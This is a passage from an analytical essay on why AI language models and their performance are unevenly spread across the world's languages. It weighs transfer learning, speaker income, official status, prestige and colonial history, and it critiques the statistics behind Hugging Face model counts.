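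The third row shows the most important gain, because small languages lack text, and developers often can't buy more of it the way they can buy more compute. Needing a third less text is valuable, but the calculation still assumes 6.85 billion tokens in every language, about nine times the Swahili in MADLAD-400. The formula also leaves out the discount for repeated text. It therefore describes adding Hindi, which has enough text, better than adding Swahili.

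### Starting from a model that already exists

Few teams that want a model for one language have to train a multilingual model themselves, because they can take one that somebody else has trained and continue training it. To compare this with training from scratch, Longpre and colleagues trained a model on 420 languages, continued training it on one language at a time, and tracked its loss against that of a new model trained only on that language.

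The adapted model began far ahead, but the new one, trained on a single language, improved faster and overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. It was therefore usually better to adapt a model below that range and to train a new one above it. The new model probably improved faster because it didn't have to keep room for 419 other languages, although Longpre and colleagues don't explain why the crossover point differs between languages.

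Most languages have far fewer than 144 billion tokens. Longpre and colleagues list MADLAD-400 totals for six languages, and only English, Russian and French have more than 283 billion. Chinese has 125 billion, Hindi 7.9 billion and Swahili 0.77 billion. A new Swahili model would have to train on all the available Swahili text nearly 190 times to reach even the lower threshold of 144 billion, and the discount for repetition suggests that most of those passes would be worthless.

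These thresholds are for models with 2 billion weights. The team estimates that the compute needed for training from scratch to beat adapting an existing model grows with the 1.65th power of model size. A model four times as large therefore needs about two and a half times as many tokens to reach that point, so adapting an existing model is the better choice for more languages as models get larger.

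This makes entry much cheaper. The Chichewa team at Microsoft continued training Google's Gemma 3 on 433 million tokens, about one 330th of the lower threshold, and needed proportionally little compute. Google had already paid for the rest, so its large investment in widely spoken languages became a free input for a language it had little commercial reason to serve. That investment lowered the cost of competing with Google, at least for anyone adapting the model to a language that Google neglects. In a market where an early lead locks in, one would expect the leader's investment to raise that cost.

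However, a team can adapt a model only if its developer releases the weights, and the companies with the strongest models mostly don't. The team also inherits the developer's decisions about which languages to include in training and how the tokeniser splits them. In the mixture that Longpre and colleagues used, English had 5% of the tokens, about 50 other languages had 1.42% each, and Yoruba had 0.06%. They chose these shares to spread training across languages more evenly than the web does. A developer without that priority would leave other teams less to build on.

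### Languages that gain less

Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative transfer scores with all the other languages in the grid, and Longpre and colleagues don't explain why. Script may partly explain Urdu's scores, since Urdu is close to Hindi in speech but uses a form of the Arabic script. It can't be the whole explanation, because the study also included Persian, which shares most of Urdu's letters.

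Larger models seem to do better in Urdu than these scores suggest. Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 72.0 in Urdu, 71.8 in Hindi and 73.7 in English. GPT-4.1 had a wider gap, scoring 68.3 in Urdu and 79.8 in English. Predicting Urdu text and answering exam questions in Urdu are different skills, so good exam scores don't refute the text-prediction results. But they make it hard to argue that negative transfer in a model with 2 billion weights means a much larger model will also do badly in that language.

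*ATLAS* tested only small models, which limits its conclusions. The largest had 8 billion weights, and DeepSeek-R1 has more than 80 times as many. Interference shrank as models grew, which favours the optimists. But nobody has published a comparable grid for models of the size people now use, and a constant such as φ that fits small models may not fit large ones.

The best recent evidence of a remaining gap comes from mathematics. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, in 18 languages that such tests usually omit. On a score that gives harder problems more weight, the models averaged 2.15 points lower in these languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap was smallest in Greek and Polish, at 0.67 points, and largest in Chuvash and Amharic, at 4.86. A language's rank also correlated fairly closely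 with its resource class (rank correlation of 0.646).

A two-point drop matters because most of the scores were very low. A model that scores 8 out of 100 in English loses a quarter of its score if it drops 2 points. Hämmerl and colleagues allowed only about 2,000 tokens per answer, and many models ran out before finishing. This limit may have lowered the Amharic scores in particular, because the same problem takes more tokens in Amharic than in English.

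The stronger models scored much more evenly across languages. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2 in the high-resource languages and 15.7 in the other 18. It scored 15.0 in Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 7,000 speakers. No developer could have reached that score from Lower Sorbian text alone. Lower Sorbian is related to Polish and Czech and shares their script, so it is well placed to benefit from transfer. Amharic has about 32 million speakers, but only a few languages share its script, and none of them has much text online. The script effect in *ATLAS* fits the larger gap in Amharic better than any explanation based on the number of speakers does.

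Hämmerl and colleagues tried translating the problems into a high-resource language and telling the models to reason in English, but neither helped most models much. This counts against the simplest version of the case, in which a model learns mathematics once and then needs only to understand the question, because translation should then recover most of the lost points. Some of the failure may be due to the translation software, which can garble a problem. But when people read a sample of the models' reasoning, they found it less coherent in the 18 languages, and the models often switched to English partway through. Some of the ability evidently doesn't carry over between languages, or doesn't carry over reliably.

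### What the scores leave out

Most multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and MMLU's questions were originally written for Americans. A model can therefore do well on MMLU in Yoruba while knowing little about Nigerian law or Yoruba history. Tests written from local material suggest that the best models do know a good deal about such subjects. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages, and Anthropic reports an average of 90.5% for Mythos 5. On MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, Anthropic reports 93.0% for Fable 5.1. Both scores are averages, so poor results in a few languages would hardly lower them. Exams also cover only the local knowledge that somebody has written down and standardised.

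Translation quality is a separate problem. Global MMLU combines translations by professionals, volunteers and Google Translate, and Xuan and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell a weak model from a bad translation. It is also hard to predict how much correction machine translation will need. Native speakers checking the drafts for *PluraMath* revised all 500 problems in Uzbek and Kazakh, 427 in Polish, 14 in Ukrainian and fewer than 10 in Hindi. Without this check, a test could understate a model's ability if the questions make no sense, or overstate it, as may have happened with the Chichewa chatbot.

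A multiple-choice test also measures reading more than writing. To score 98.5 in Yoruba, relative to English, a model has to understand the question and pick an answer, and it can do the reasoning in English. Writing a letter to a landlord in natural Yoruba and following Yoruba speech are different tasks. Shared training should help more with knowledge, which is much the same in every language, than with idiom, which varies by language. The scores that show the fastest catching up therefore measure the skill that transfers most easily.

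Most languages appear in none of the well-known tests that Massoud and Ahmadi examined. The Anthropic page covers only 15 languages, including English, and even Yoruba, the lowest-scoring of them, has tens of millions of speakers. A language gets into a test because someone can translate the questions, which usually means it has more text and more trained linguists than the languages left out. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded many wrong answers across 203 languages. The models they tested were older than the latest ones, but the results are still a reason not to assume that Yoruba's progress is typical.

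Making more tests is not especially expensive. Xuan and colleagues put the total cost of theirs at nearly $80,000, including running the models, or less than $3,000 for each of the 29 languages. But they used a Claude model to translate the questions, and Hämmerl and colleagues also started from machine-translated drafts, a method they acknowledge works only for languages with at least basic translation software. For many of the smallest languages, people would have to translate every question, which would cost much more.

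## The case that income, state support and prestige set the order

According to the two previous accounts, the causes of the ranking lie inside AI development. According to a third, AI developers inherited the ranking, which had been set by which languages governments used in schools and courts, how much money their speakers had, and which ways of speaking people respected.

A wealthy state with an official language pays for broadband and for schools, universities and publishing in that language. Its citizens write a lot online, its engineers build models and its companies buy them. Wealth and state support are then a common cause of text, infrastructure and models, which grow together even if none of them adds to the others.

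In the plausible version of this argument, a high-status language gets text and then models, but the models don't bring it more text or money. Its lead would then last as long as its status does, without growing on its own. The strictest version, in which text plays no causal role, can't be right because models need text.

### How much speaker numbers explain

The obvious alternative to all of this is that popular languages get more models. Occhini and colleagues tested it on the 1,732 languages with at least one model on Hugging Face, by fitting a line to the logarithms of speaker numbers and model counts. The result is roughly

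models ∝ speakers^0.312

so a language with ten times as many speakers has about twice as many models. Speaker numbers explain about 30% of the variation (R² = 0.304). Without the 20 most spoken languages the share is still 26%, so a few giants don't account for the result. The regression leaves out languages with no models and can't show why they have none.

Some languages are far from the fitted line. Wu Chinese, with about 80 million speakers, and Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million, have 10 models each. Chittagonian has about 13 million speakers and one model. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. On the fitted line, Igbo would have nearly five times as many as Breton.

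Each of these cases is weak evidence alone. Wu and Nigerian Pidgin are below the line by about 1.6 times the typical scatter, and chance would put about one language in 18 at least that far below. Labels may also undercount models for Wu, because a developer can list a model that handles Wu under Chinese. The geographical pattern is harder to dismiss. The large languages far below the line are concentrated in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, and those far above it are overwhelmingly European.

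### Income

Speakers with more money are more attractive customers, and they can afford more computers and universities. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, gave each language a share of its country's GDP in proportion to its speakers. Nahuatl speakers are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, for example, so Nahuatl got 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. This figure predicted the number of research papers on a language better than the number of users did.

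The two predictors, number of speakers and GDP, overlap heavily because a language's GDP here is its number of speakers multiplied by the country's average income. GDP's advantage as a predictor must therefore come from income. The method also assumes that Nahuatl speakers earn as much as other Mexicans, which probably overstates their spending power. Blasi and colleagues do not settle what causes the pattern.

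Income is also linked to how much text a language has and how accurately models answer questions about a country. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* reports a correlation of 0.56 between the GDP of a language's speakers and the number of Wikipedia articles in that language. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable events around the world. Their accuracy for a country rose with its GDP, human development and schooling, and this link was stronger when the questions were in the country's own language. Accuracy had little relation to population.

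The best models seem not to follow this pattern, at least in Europe. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. Among the seven open-weight models, scores tended to rise with the size of the economy behind a language. The rank correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, though only the two strongest were statistically significant. The correlations for the two commercial models were −0.13 and −0.02. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English.

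Income may therefore affect how much effort goes into a language without limiting how well a model can eventually work in it. But the study covers few languages from poor countries. Hakimov and colleagues also point out that richer economies produce more web text, so income and text are not independent explanations.

A rich country can also neglect most of its languages. Occhini and colleagues found that 14.7% of Nigeria's languages have at least one model, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia. Within the United States, California has the most languages without a model. Wealth evidently helps a language only if somebody spends it on that language, and in many countries that depends on the state.

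### Official status

The best evidence on official status compares languages of roughly similar size. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* divides the languages in the top population class of the language catalogue Ethnologue into those supported by institutions such as schools and governments, and those in stable everyday use without such support. The figures are from late 2021.

| Service | Covers, of 217 large languages with institutional support | Covers, of 133 large, stable languages without it |
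|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 67% | 18% |
| Facebook's interface | 47% | 5% |
| Early multilingual models (mBERT or XLM-R) | 41% | 6% |
| Google Translate | 41% | 1.5% |

The top population class is broad, so the supported languages may still be larger on average, but size alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 41% to 1.5%. Institutional support did not guarantee that a language was included in the two early models, however, and more than half of the large, supported languages missing from them were African.

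A state can influence AI unintentionally by standardizing spelling. *Versteasch du mi?* draws on sociolinguists' argument that language models depend on earlier nation-building. Governments chose a standard form of a language, and mass schooling taught it to whole populations, which produced a large amount of text consistent enough for a model to learn its patterns. Kurdish has more than 40 million speakers, but they live in several states, spell in different ways and have faced political suppression. Only two of its varieties have even modest resources for AI.

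The fitted power law for languages on Hugging Face steepens at rank 116, and nearly all the languages above that rank are official languages of states or international bodies. Occhini and colleagues interpret this rank as a threshold between languages with and without institutional support. The pattern is also compatible with the influence of early multilingual datasets, since official languages were more likely to have the text needed for inclusion. To judge how much official status protects a language, one would also need to know how many official languages rank lower.

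Finnish, Ingrian and the Inari, North and South Sámi languages have far more models than their speaker numbers predict. Occhini and colleagues credit the EU's support for minority languages, but they don't measure that support. Finland is also rich and well connected, so the example doesn't separate the effect of public funding from that of income. Equal legal status hasn't brought equal technology either. *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (2025) notes that all 24 official EU languages have the same legal standing, yet the European Parliament has recognised an imbalance in their technological support.

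### Prestige

Nigerian Pidgin shows that low prestige can hold back technology for a widely spoken language. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) estimates that Pidgin has over 100 million speakers and describes the technology for it as poor. Languages that grew out of contact between other languages often lack recognised status, people write them in varying ways, and many look down on them. Moroccan Arabic has a similar problem. More than 90% of Morocco's roughly 40 million people speak it, and the country has the internet access and schooling that AI development needs, but developers tend to prefer Modern Standard Arabic.

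Prestige can also attract developers to languages that have no customers or state support. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English have unusually many models, probably because scholars value them and their texts are out of copyright. In May 2013, Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for a television series. According to Occhini and colleagues, no such system existed then for Somali, Cantonese or Igbo. Developers' tastes are evidently a separate cause, though a minor one for most languages.

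### Colonial history

Khanna and Li connect income, status and prestige through colonial history. They compare languages using a vitality score for strength offline and a digitality score for strength online. Vitality combines the number of first-language speakers with a standard scale of how far parents pass the language on and institutions use it. Digitality combines web pages, Wikipedia articles, Hugging Face datasets and models, and entries in a catalogue of language archives. Subtracting vitality from digitality gives a representation score, which is negative if a language is weaker online than offline.

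| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

The shares are approximate and add up to 102%. They also don't fit the stated method. Khanna and Li say they split both scores at the median, which would make the Digital Echoes as numerous as the Invisible Giants, apart from ties. But in the table, about 60% of languages score high on vitality and 39% on digitality. Khanna and Li may have split at the average score instead. The size of the Invisible Giants group therefore depends on the cutoffs used.

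The argument from colonial history relies more on where these languages are spoken. The Invisible Giants are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Indigenous regions of the Americas, while even small European languages tend to be stronger online than their size suggests. Khanna and Li argue that colonial governments ranked local languages as inferior and that the ranking outlived colonial rule. Engineers later designed text encoding, keyboards, spell-checkers and search engines mainly for Western languages. Missionaries had already treated languages as separate objects to collect and describe, and language codes and datasets continue that approach.

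The pattern fits the argument, but no variable in the analysis measures colonial rule. Many former colonies are also poor, so a map of income might look much the same. A better test would compare languages in countries with similar incomes but different colonial histories. Wu's position is also hard to explain by foreign rule alone, since the language that overshadows it is Mandarin.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) makes a similar argument about writing systems. Of 158 living scripts, 60 lack complete digital support, and four language models gave the same wrong answers to 172 questions about the features of scripts. Fukui attributes the shared errors to training text that carries imperial inequalities, rather than to the design of any one model. The errors suggest a common source, but they don't show that imperial inequalities caused them.

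### Social conditions and AI resources side by side

Occhini and colleagues also estimated how well social conditions and existing AI resources each predict the number of models. They used principal component analysis to reduce 24 indicators, many of which overlap, to a few weighted combinations called components. Two components captured 58.4% of the variation in the indicators. One mostly reflects socioeconomic conditions and infrastructure, especially internet use, education and the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The other reflects AI resources, especially web text, datasets and active Wikipedia editors.

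Both components predicted the logarithm of the number of models in the same regression. The coefficient was 0.229 for AI resources (standard error 0.014) and 0.215 for social conditions and infrastructure (standard error 0.044). If the logarithm is natural, a one-unit rise in either score is associated with roughly a quarter more models. The coefficients differ by much less than their uncertainty, so neither component is clearly stronger.

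Supporters of the feedback explanation can point to the first coefficient. If social conditions explained everything, AI resources should add nothing once the regression controls for them, yet they add about as much as social conditions do. Supporters can also point to the raw indicators, in which social conditions and AI resources hardly correlate across languages. If regional wealth drove both, they should rise together.

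Part of the reason may be that the team gave each language the income of the region or country at its geographical centre. A large official language and a tiny neighbour can therefore get the same income, even though the larger one has thousands of times as much web text. Regional wealth looks like a weak common cause, but the status of a language can vary widely within one region, and the two components use only continuous measures, so they leave out the yes-or-no indicator of institutional status.

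Institutional status was a candidate for a second regression, on individually selected indicators, but it was not among the clear predictors. Those were the existence of a Bible translation, the number of speakers, and the amounts of translated text and recorded speech. This result counts against status only if status works separately from text. If governments help a language by getting people to write in it, a regression that holds the amount of text constant removes that effect.

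Having a Bible translation had the largest coefficient, 3.287, compared with 1.690 for the number of speakers. If the scale is a natural log, a language with a Bible would have about 27 times as many models as an otherwise similar language without one. A Bible is useful training text, but one book is unlikely to have so large an effect. A translation also shows that the language has a writing system and that somebody, often a missionary, once studied it closely. The translation could therefore lead directly to more models, reflect an older cause, or both.

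Occhini and colleagues prefer the regression on two components because it has a much lower BIC, a score that rewards close fit and penalises complexity. It scored 15,181, and the regression on selected indicators scored 31,649. BIC can rank two regressions only if they use the same languages and the same outcome on the same scale. That seems doubtful here. If both used all 6,003 languages, the gap would imply that the typical error in one was about four times that in the other:

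e^((31,649 − 15,181) / (2 × 6,003)) ≈ 3.9

With fewer languages, the implied ratio would be even larger. Two regressions that draw on much the same information should not differ so much. Their degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent cases behind a coefficient, also differ widely: about 5 for the selected indicators, and 270 and 2,412 for the two components. The BIC values are therefore poor evidence that social conditions and AI resources contribute separately, and the two coefficients are better evidence.

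Even those coefficients can't rule out that one earlier cause drives both a language's AI resources and its models. The AI component includes the number of datasets on Hugging Face, and the people who upload datasets for a language may also upload models. Controlling for an imperfect measure of status would also leave a misleading correlation between resources and models. In an invented example, true status correlates at 0.8 with AI resources and at 0.7 with models, and nothing else connects the two. Resources and models then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Holding true status constant would reduce this to zero, but holding constant indicators that correlate at only 0.7 with true status would leave about 0.40.

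A cross-section, which compares many languages at a single point in time, can show that speaker numbers are not enough to explain model counts and that AI resources matter beyond the measured social conditions. It can't show whether models led to text, text led to models, or status led to both. Both accounts may also be right, with colonial history or state policy creating the first lead and feedback enlarging it.

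### Data that would separate the accounts

Separating the accounts takes yearly records of text, models, investment, income and legal status for the same languages. Researchers could then compare each language with its own past, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as its colonial history. In simplified form:

new models = a + b × last year's text + c × last year's status

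new text = d + e × last year's models + f × last year's status

Here a and d are constants for each language. Everyone expects b to be positive, because models need text. The disagreement is about e. If models lead people to write more in a language, e is positive, and the added text in turn helps the models. If status alone sets the order, e is close to zero. The same test could use investment in place of text.

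A widening gap in model counts would not show whether concentration reinforces itself. If status brings one language 500 new models a year and another 5, the gap grows by 495 every year without any feedback.

Sudden changes would be more informative. If a government makes a language official and the amount of text and number of models in that language then increase, status is probably a cause. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would need cases where a language gained a model for reasons unrelated to its status, such as an engineer's hobby or an arbitrary cut-off in a list. If that language then gained more text and investment than similar languages without a model, status could not explain the difference.

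## Do the model counts show feedback, or only inequality?

The model counts that Occhini and colleagues collected are the main evidence for the self-reinforcing account. They can seem to support three claims that need different evidence. A single count of models per language is enough to show that models are unevenly spread across languages. Showing that this inequality is growing requires the same measure, such as a Gini coefficient or English's share of all models, at several dates. Showing that the inequality causes its own growth also requires evidence that a language gains models because it already has many, rather than because of its official status or its speakers' income.

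Whether inequality is growing depends partly on how you measure it. Suppose one language has 1,000 models, another has 10, and both counts grow by 50% in a year, to 1,500 and 15. The gap widens from 990 to 1,485, but the first language still has 100 times as many models as the second. If this continues, the gap grows by 50% every year, which is exponential growth. So the conclusion that divides are "widening exponentially" could be true even if every language were growing at the same rate, which would leave the Gini coefficient constant.

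Equal percentage growth also doesn't require feedback. In the last section's example, status brings 500 new models a year to one language and 5 to another. If both start with no models, they have 1,000 and 10 after two years, and both grow by 50% in the third year. The numbers are the same as before, although existing models had no effect on new ones.

### Growth by luck and growth by copying

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Applied to languages, the rule is

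next year's models = this year's models × (1 + g)

where g is a random growth rate, drawn from the same distribution for large and small languages. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum:

ln(models after T years) = ln(models at the start) + ln(1 + g₁) + ... + ln(1 + g_T)

A sum of many independent random terms is roughly bell-shaped, so the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve that gets wider each year, and the counts themselves follow a log-normal distribution. Suppose 32 languages start with 100 models each, and every year each language has an even chance of doubling its count or staying the same. After five years, we would expect one language to have 3,200 models and one to still have 100. The Gini coefficient would have risen from 0 to about 0.40, even though every language had the same odds.

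Copying plays an explicit part in the model that the economist Herbert Simon published in 1955. For languages, it works like this:

1. Start with one model in one language.
2. Add a model. With probability ρ, it is the first in its language.
3. Otherwise, its developer picks an existing model at random and uses the same language.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If a language has S of the t existing models, its expected gain at the next step is (1 − ρ) × S/t. A language with 30% of the models therefore gets 30% of the copies on average. This is the simplest form of cumulative advantage, and it produces a power law with exponent 1 − ρ.

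*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2016) shows that the first group to appear in the model ends up about 1/ρ times as large as the power law predicts, where ρ is the chance that each step starts a new group. This happens because the second group takes about 1/ρ steps to appear, and until then every new member joins the first. The paper compares the model with citations to 692 papers about "scale-free networks". The fitted exponent was 0.89, and the founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the fitted line predicted.

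The Hugging Face counts look similar, with an exponent of 0.89 among the top languages and English about ten times above the line, but the simplest version of Simon's model doesn't fit them. An exponent of 0.89 implies that ρ is 0.11, so about one new model in nine would have to be the first in its language. An undated table posted on Hugging Face lists 236,957 models for English, 43% of the total across languages, so the total is about 549,000. Occhini and colleagues found only 1,732 languages with any models, so ρ was closer to 0.003 on average. At that value, Simon's model would put English about 300 times above the line. It also can't produce an exponent above 1, whereas the exponent below rank 116 is 1.69. A version in which ρ falls over time might fit better, but it would need testing.

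The order of the languages is also hard to explain by copying and luck alone. When Dodds and colleagues ran Simon's model 1,000 times, the final rank of each group from about the tenth arrival onwards typically varied a hundredfold between runs. If luck had determined which languages lead on Hugging Face, the top 116 should be a mix of official and unofficial languages. Nearly all of them are official, so something other than luck evidently helped to put them there, even if copying then enlarged their lead.

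### Testing growth against starting size

A more direct test is to check whether languages with more models grow faster in percentage terms:

ln(next year's models / this year's models) = a + b × ln(this year's models) + error

On average, the new ratio between two languages' model counts is the old ratio raised to the power 1 + b, where b is the slope. The table starts again from 1,000 and 10 models and assumes that the smaller language grows by 50%.

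| Slope b | Larger language | Smaller language | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 1,888 | 15 | 1,873 | 126 |
| 0 | 1,500 | 15 | 1,485 | 100 |
| −0.05 | 1,191 | 15 | 1,176 | 79 |

The absolute gap widens in every row, even when the smaller language is catching up in relative terms. The slope is positive if leaders grow proportionally faster, as they would in a market heading towards one winner, and negative if smaller languages do. Gibrat's and Simon's models predict a slope of zero, but fixed yearly additions eventually produce the same result.

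Even a positive slope wouldn't prove that size causes growth, because the larger languages may also have richer speakers or more supportive governments. A zero slope wouldn't rule out feedback either, since Simon's model produces one even though it is almost entirely feedback. To tell copying from fixed additions, you would again need languages that gained models by chance. Those gains should lead to further models only if copying is at work.

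The regression also leaves out the worst-served languages, because they have zero models and zero has no logarithm. A single release can change the result too. *An Analysis of Multilingual Models on Hugging Face* (2025) reports that Goldfish, a set of small models for 350 languages and scripts, increased the number of models available for a language by 60% on average. In the regression, this would look like rapid catching up.

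Occhini and colleagues don't report such a regression. The closest thing is AI World's *The growing number of non-English Models* (2025), which compares percentage growth between 2024 and 2025. Ukrainian, Swedish, Arabic, Turkish and Chinese grew fastest, and the largest languages generally grew more slowly. This suggests a negative slope among well-served languages, although Chinese is also the second-largest language on the platform. AI World gives no growth rates, may have counted updated models as well as new ones, and doesn't cover the languages with the fewest models.

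### What the five years of data can support

Occhini and colleagues tested for a "rich-get-richer" dynamic by regressing the logarithm of a language's model count on the logarithm of its rank. They took a negative, statistically significant slope as support. But languages are ranked from most models to fewest, so the slope is negative whenever the counts differ. The counts 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 give a slope of −0.24 with a p-value of about 0.01, although nothing about them suggests that the rich are getting richer. The steepness of the slope indicates how unequal the counts are, but its sign is not evidence of how they became unequal.

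A series of yearly exponents, English shares or Gini coefficients would show whether inequality rose. The team plotted the distribution for each year but didn't publish any of these series. The supplement does give the standard deviation of the errors around a Zipf line with an exponent of exactly 1. The errors are in logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, a typical count was off the line by the following factors:

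| December | Models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 2021 | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 2022 | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 2023 | 3.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 2024 | 2.0 times | 1.1 times |

The model counts therefore moved away from a Zipf distribution for three years and then part of the way back. Only the dataset counts ended much closer to it than they began, which weakens the idea that both were settling into Zipf's law. Distance from a Zipf distribution also doesn't measure inequality, since counts can differ from it by being either more equal or less equal.

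The yearly gains of up to 50,000 models for English and 4.15 for the languages at the bottom don't show whether the ratio between them widened, because that also depends on the starting counts. If one of those small languages had one model in December 2020 and gained 4.15 a year, it would have had 17.6 four years later. The English count would have had to grow more than 17.6-fold for the ratio to widen. It may well have done so, as the platform was new in 2020.

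### Why the shape doesn't reveal the cause

It is also difficult to infer the mechanism from the shape of the distribution by treating a power law as a sign of cumulative advantage, as Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) explain in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Researchers often cite the high R² of a straight-line fit to the logarithms, but other distributions can also give a high R². The usual formula for the error of the slope doesn't apply either, because neighbouring points on a ranked curve depend on each other, and using it makes the slope look far more certain than it is.

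Occhini and colleagues fitted a line to ranked data, which was one of the better shortcuts that Clauset and colleagues tested. On 10,000 artificial data points with a true exponent of 2.5, it gave 2.57 for whole numbers and 2.49 for continuous ones, while fits to a histogram gave 1.5 or less. That exponent describes how common each size is, so it isn't on the same scale as the 0.89 for languages. The estimated slopes for Hugging Face may therefore be reasonable, but the fit can't show that a power law is the right description.

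Clauset and colleagues recommend estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed data most probable. They then test whether the data fit about as well as real power-law data would, and compare the power law with alternative distributions. They applied this method to 24 datasets that others had suggested follow power laws. They ruled out a power law for seven, and found convincing evidence for one only in the frequencies of words in English text. A log-normal distribution remained possible for all but one dataset.

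That matters because Gibrat's random growth produces a log-normal distribution, while Simon's copying produces a power law. If the two shapes are nearly indistinguishable, it is hard to tell from the model counts which process produced them. A log-normal distribution also bends downwards on a logarithmic plot, much like two straight lines with the second one steeper. It might fit the Hugging Face counts as well as the two lines do, or better. Rank 116 would then be a point on a smooth bend and wouldn't need a special explanation.

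### Checks on the inequality itself

The evidence that models are unequally spread across languages is much stronger than the evidence for feedback. Counting only models labelled with a single language raises the Gini coefficient from 0.910 to 0.966, so multilingual labels had made the distribution look more equal than it is. Published tests are also concentrated in the languages with the most models. The distribution of models on Hugging Face in 2020 was broadly similar to that of languages in research papers from 2004 to 2020.

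A separate count supports the same conclusion. *An Analysis of Multilingual Models on Hugging Face* found that, in September 2025, 75,577 models that generate or classify text were labelled for English and 6,398 for Chinese. Of the English models, 81% were labelled for English alone. For about half of the 325 languages studied, the available models covered 100 or more languages on average, so a typical model for one of these languages wasn't built specifically for it.

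However, only 85,916 of the 373,116 models in that count had a language label. Many of the rest are probably English, because developers who work in English often don't think to mention it. English's share of labelled models also varies with the kinds of model included. It is 88% in this count, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports just over 75% across the whole platform.

### Copies, unused models and downloads

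A major new model and a slightly altered copy each add one to a model count. Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face's 2026 report, puts the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen at 151,448. In the first seven months of 2026, Hugging Face gained 180 to 210 of these a day, or at least 65,000 a year. That is more than English gained in its best year in the snapshots. Some are compressed versions that run on cheaper computers, which are useful but don't represent new investment in any language.

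Many models have hardly any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the platform's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. About 851,000 of the platform's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads. The other million or so had fewer than 200 downloads each. If English has a disproportionate share of these little-used models, its lead in useful models is smaller than its lead in the counts.

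English's lead is smaller when measured by downloads. In the table posted on Hugging Face, English has about 17 times as many models as French but only 4.5 times as many downloads. English has 43% of the total by models and 8.6% by downloads. But the table adds a multilingual model's downloads to the total of every language on its label. If someone downloads a model labelled with 100 languages, including Yoruba, and uses it only in English, the download adds as much to Yoruba's total as to English's. The 8.6% therefore doesn't estimate how much people use AI in English.

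*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) avoids this problem for datasets by grouping multilingual ones separately. English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face and 79.4% of all downloads, so weighting by downloads increases English's lead. But in the 30 days before data collection in November 2025, the English-only share of downloads was 67.6%. Multilingual datasets that include English made up 11.8% of all downloads but 20.1% of the recent ones. One month is too short to establish a trend, but this change is the opposite of growing concentration.

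Download figures need cleaning before they are used to measure demand. Longpre and colleagues found that automatic software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses, so for many of their results they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. On that measure, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their early share to other developers. This result concerns companies, not languages, but it shows that an early lead on this platform doesn't always last. The team also recorded the languages of the 2,875 most downloaded models, so a yearly series of downloads by language should be feasible.

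The largest omission from the model counts is closed commercial models. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can't be downloaded from Hugging Face, so the improvement in Claude's Yoruba scores doesn't affect the number of Yoruba models. The counts cover only open development, although they are supposed to test an account of AI development as a whole.

### The comparison with phones and computers

Occhini and colleagues also compared the spread of language models with that of mobile phones, personal computers, broadband and electric vehicles. For each technology they fitted a Gompertz curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

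adoption at time t = A × e^(−B × e^(−C × t))

A is the curve's ceiling, B shifts the curve earlier or later, and C sets how fast it rises. Language models had the lowest B (0.927) and the highest C (1.31). The team interpreted these values as "hyper-growth", unlike the usual S-shaped pattern.

Every Gompertz curve is S-shaped, though, so fitting one can't show whether the data depart from that shape. The data run from 2020 to 2024. If the observations are yearly, there are only five points for estimating the curve's three parameters. The fitted curve puts coverage at under 1% of its ceiling in 2020, then about 10%, 40%, 69% and 86% in the following four years, which is an ordinary S-curve with fast growth in the middle.

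To compare technologies with histories of different lengths, the team measured time in standard deviations of each technology's own dates, so C is also not a speed per year. One unit of time is about 1.4 years for a series of five yearly points and about 8.9 years for a series of 31. Two technologies with the same C could therefore differ sixfold in actual speed, and adding a few years with little change to the phone data would raise its C without changing how fast phones spread. Since language models probably have the shortest series, the rescaling is likely to understate their speed. They may well have spread unusually fast, but the fitted values are a poor measure of how unusual their speed was.

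The definition of adoption makes a fast start almost inevitable. All speakers of a language count as covered once it has one openly available conversational model, whether or not the model works well or anyone uses it. A developer can therefore cover hundreds of millions of speakers by releasing one model that lists many languages, while a phone company has to sell millions of phones to reach millions of people. People who speak two covered languages count twice, as the team acknowledges.

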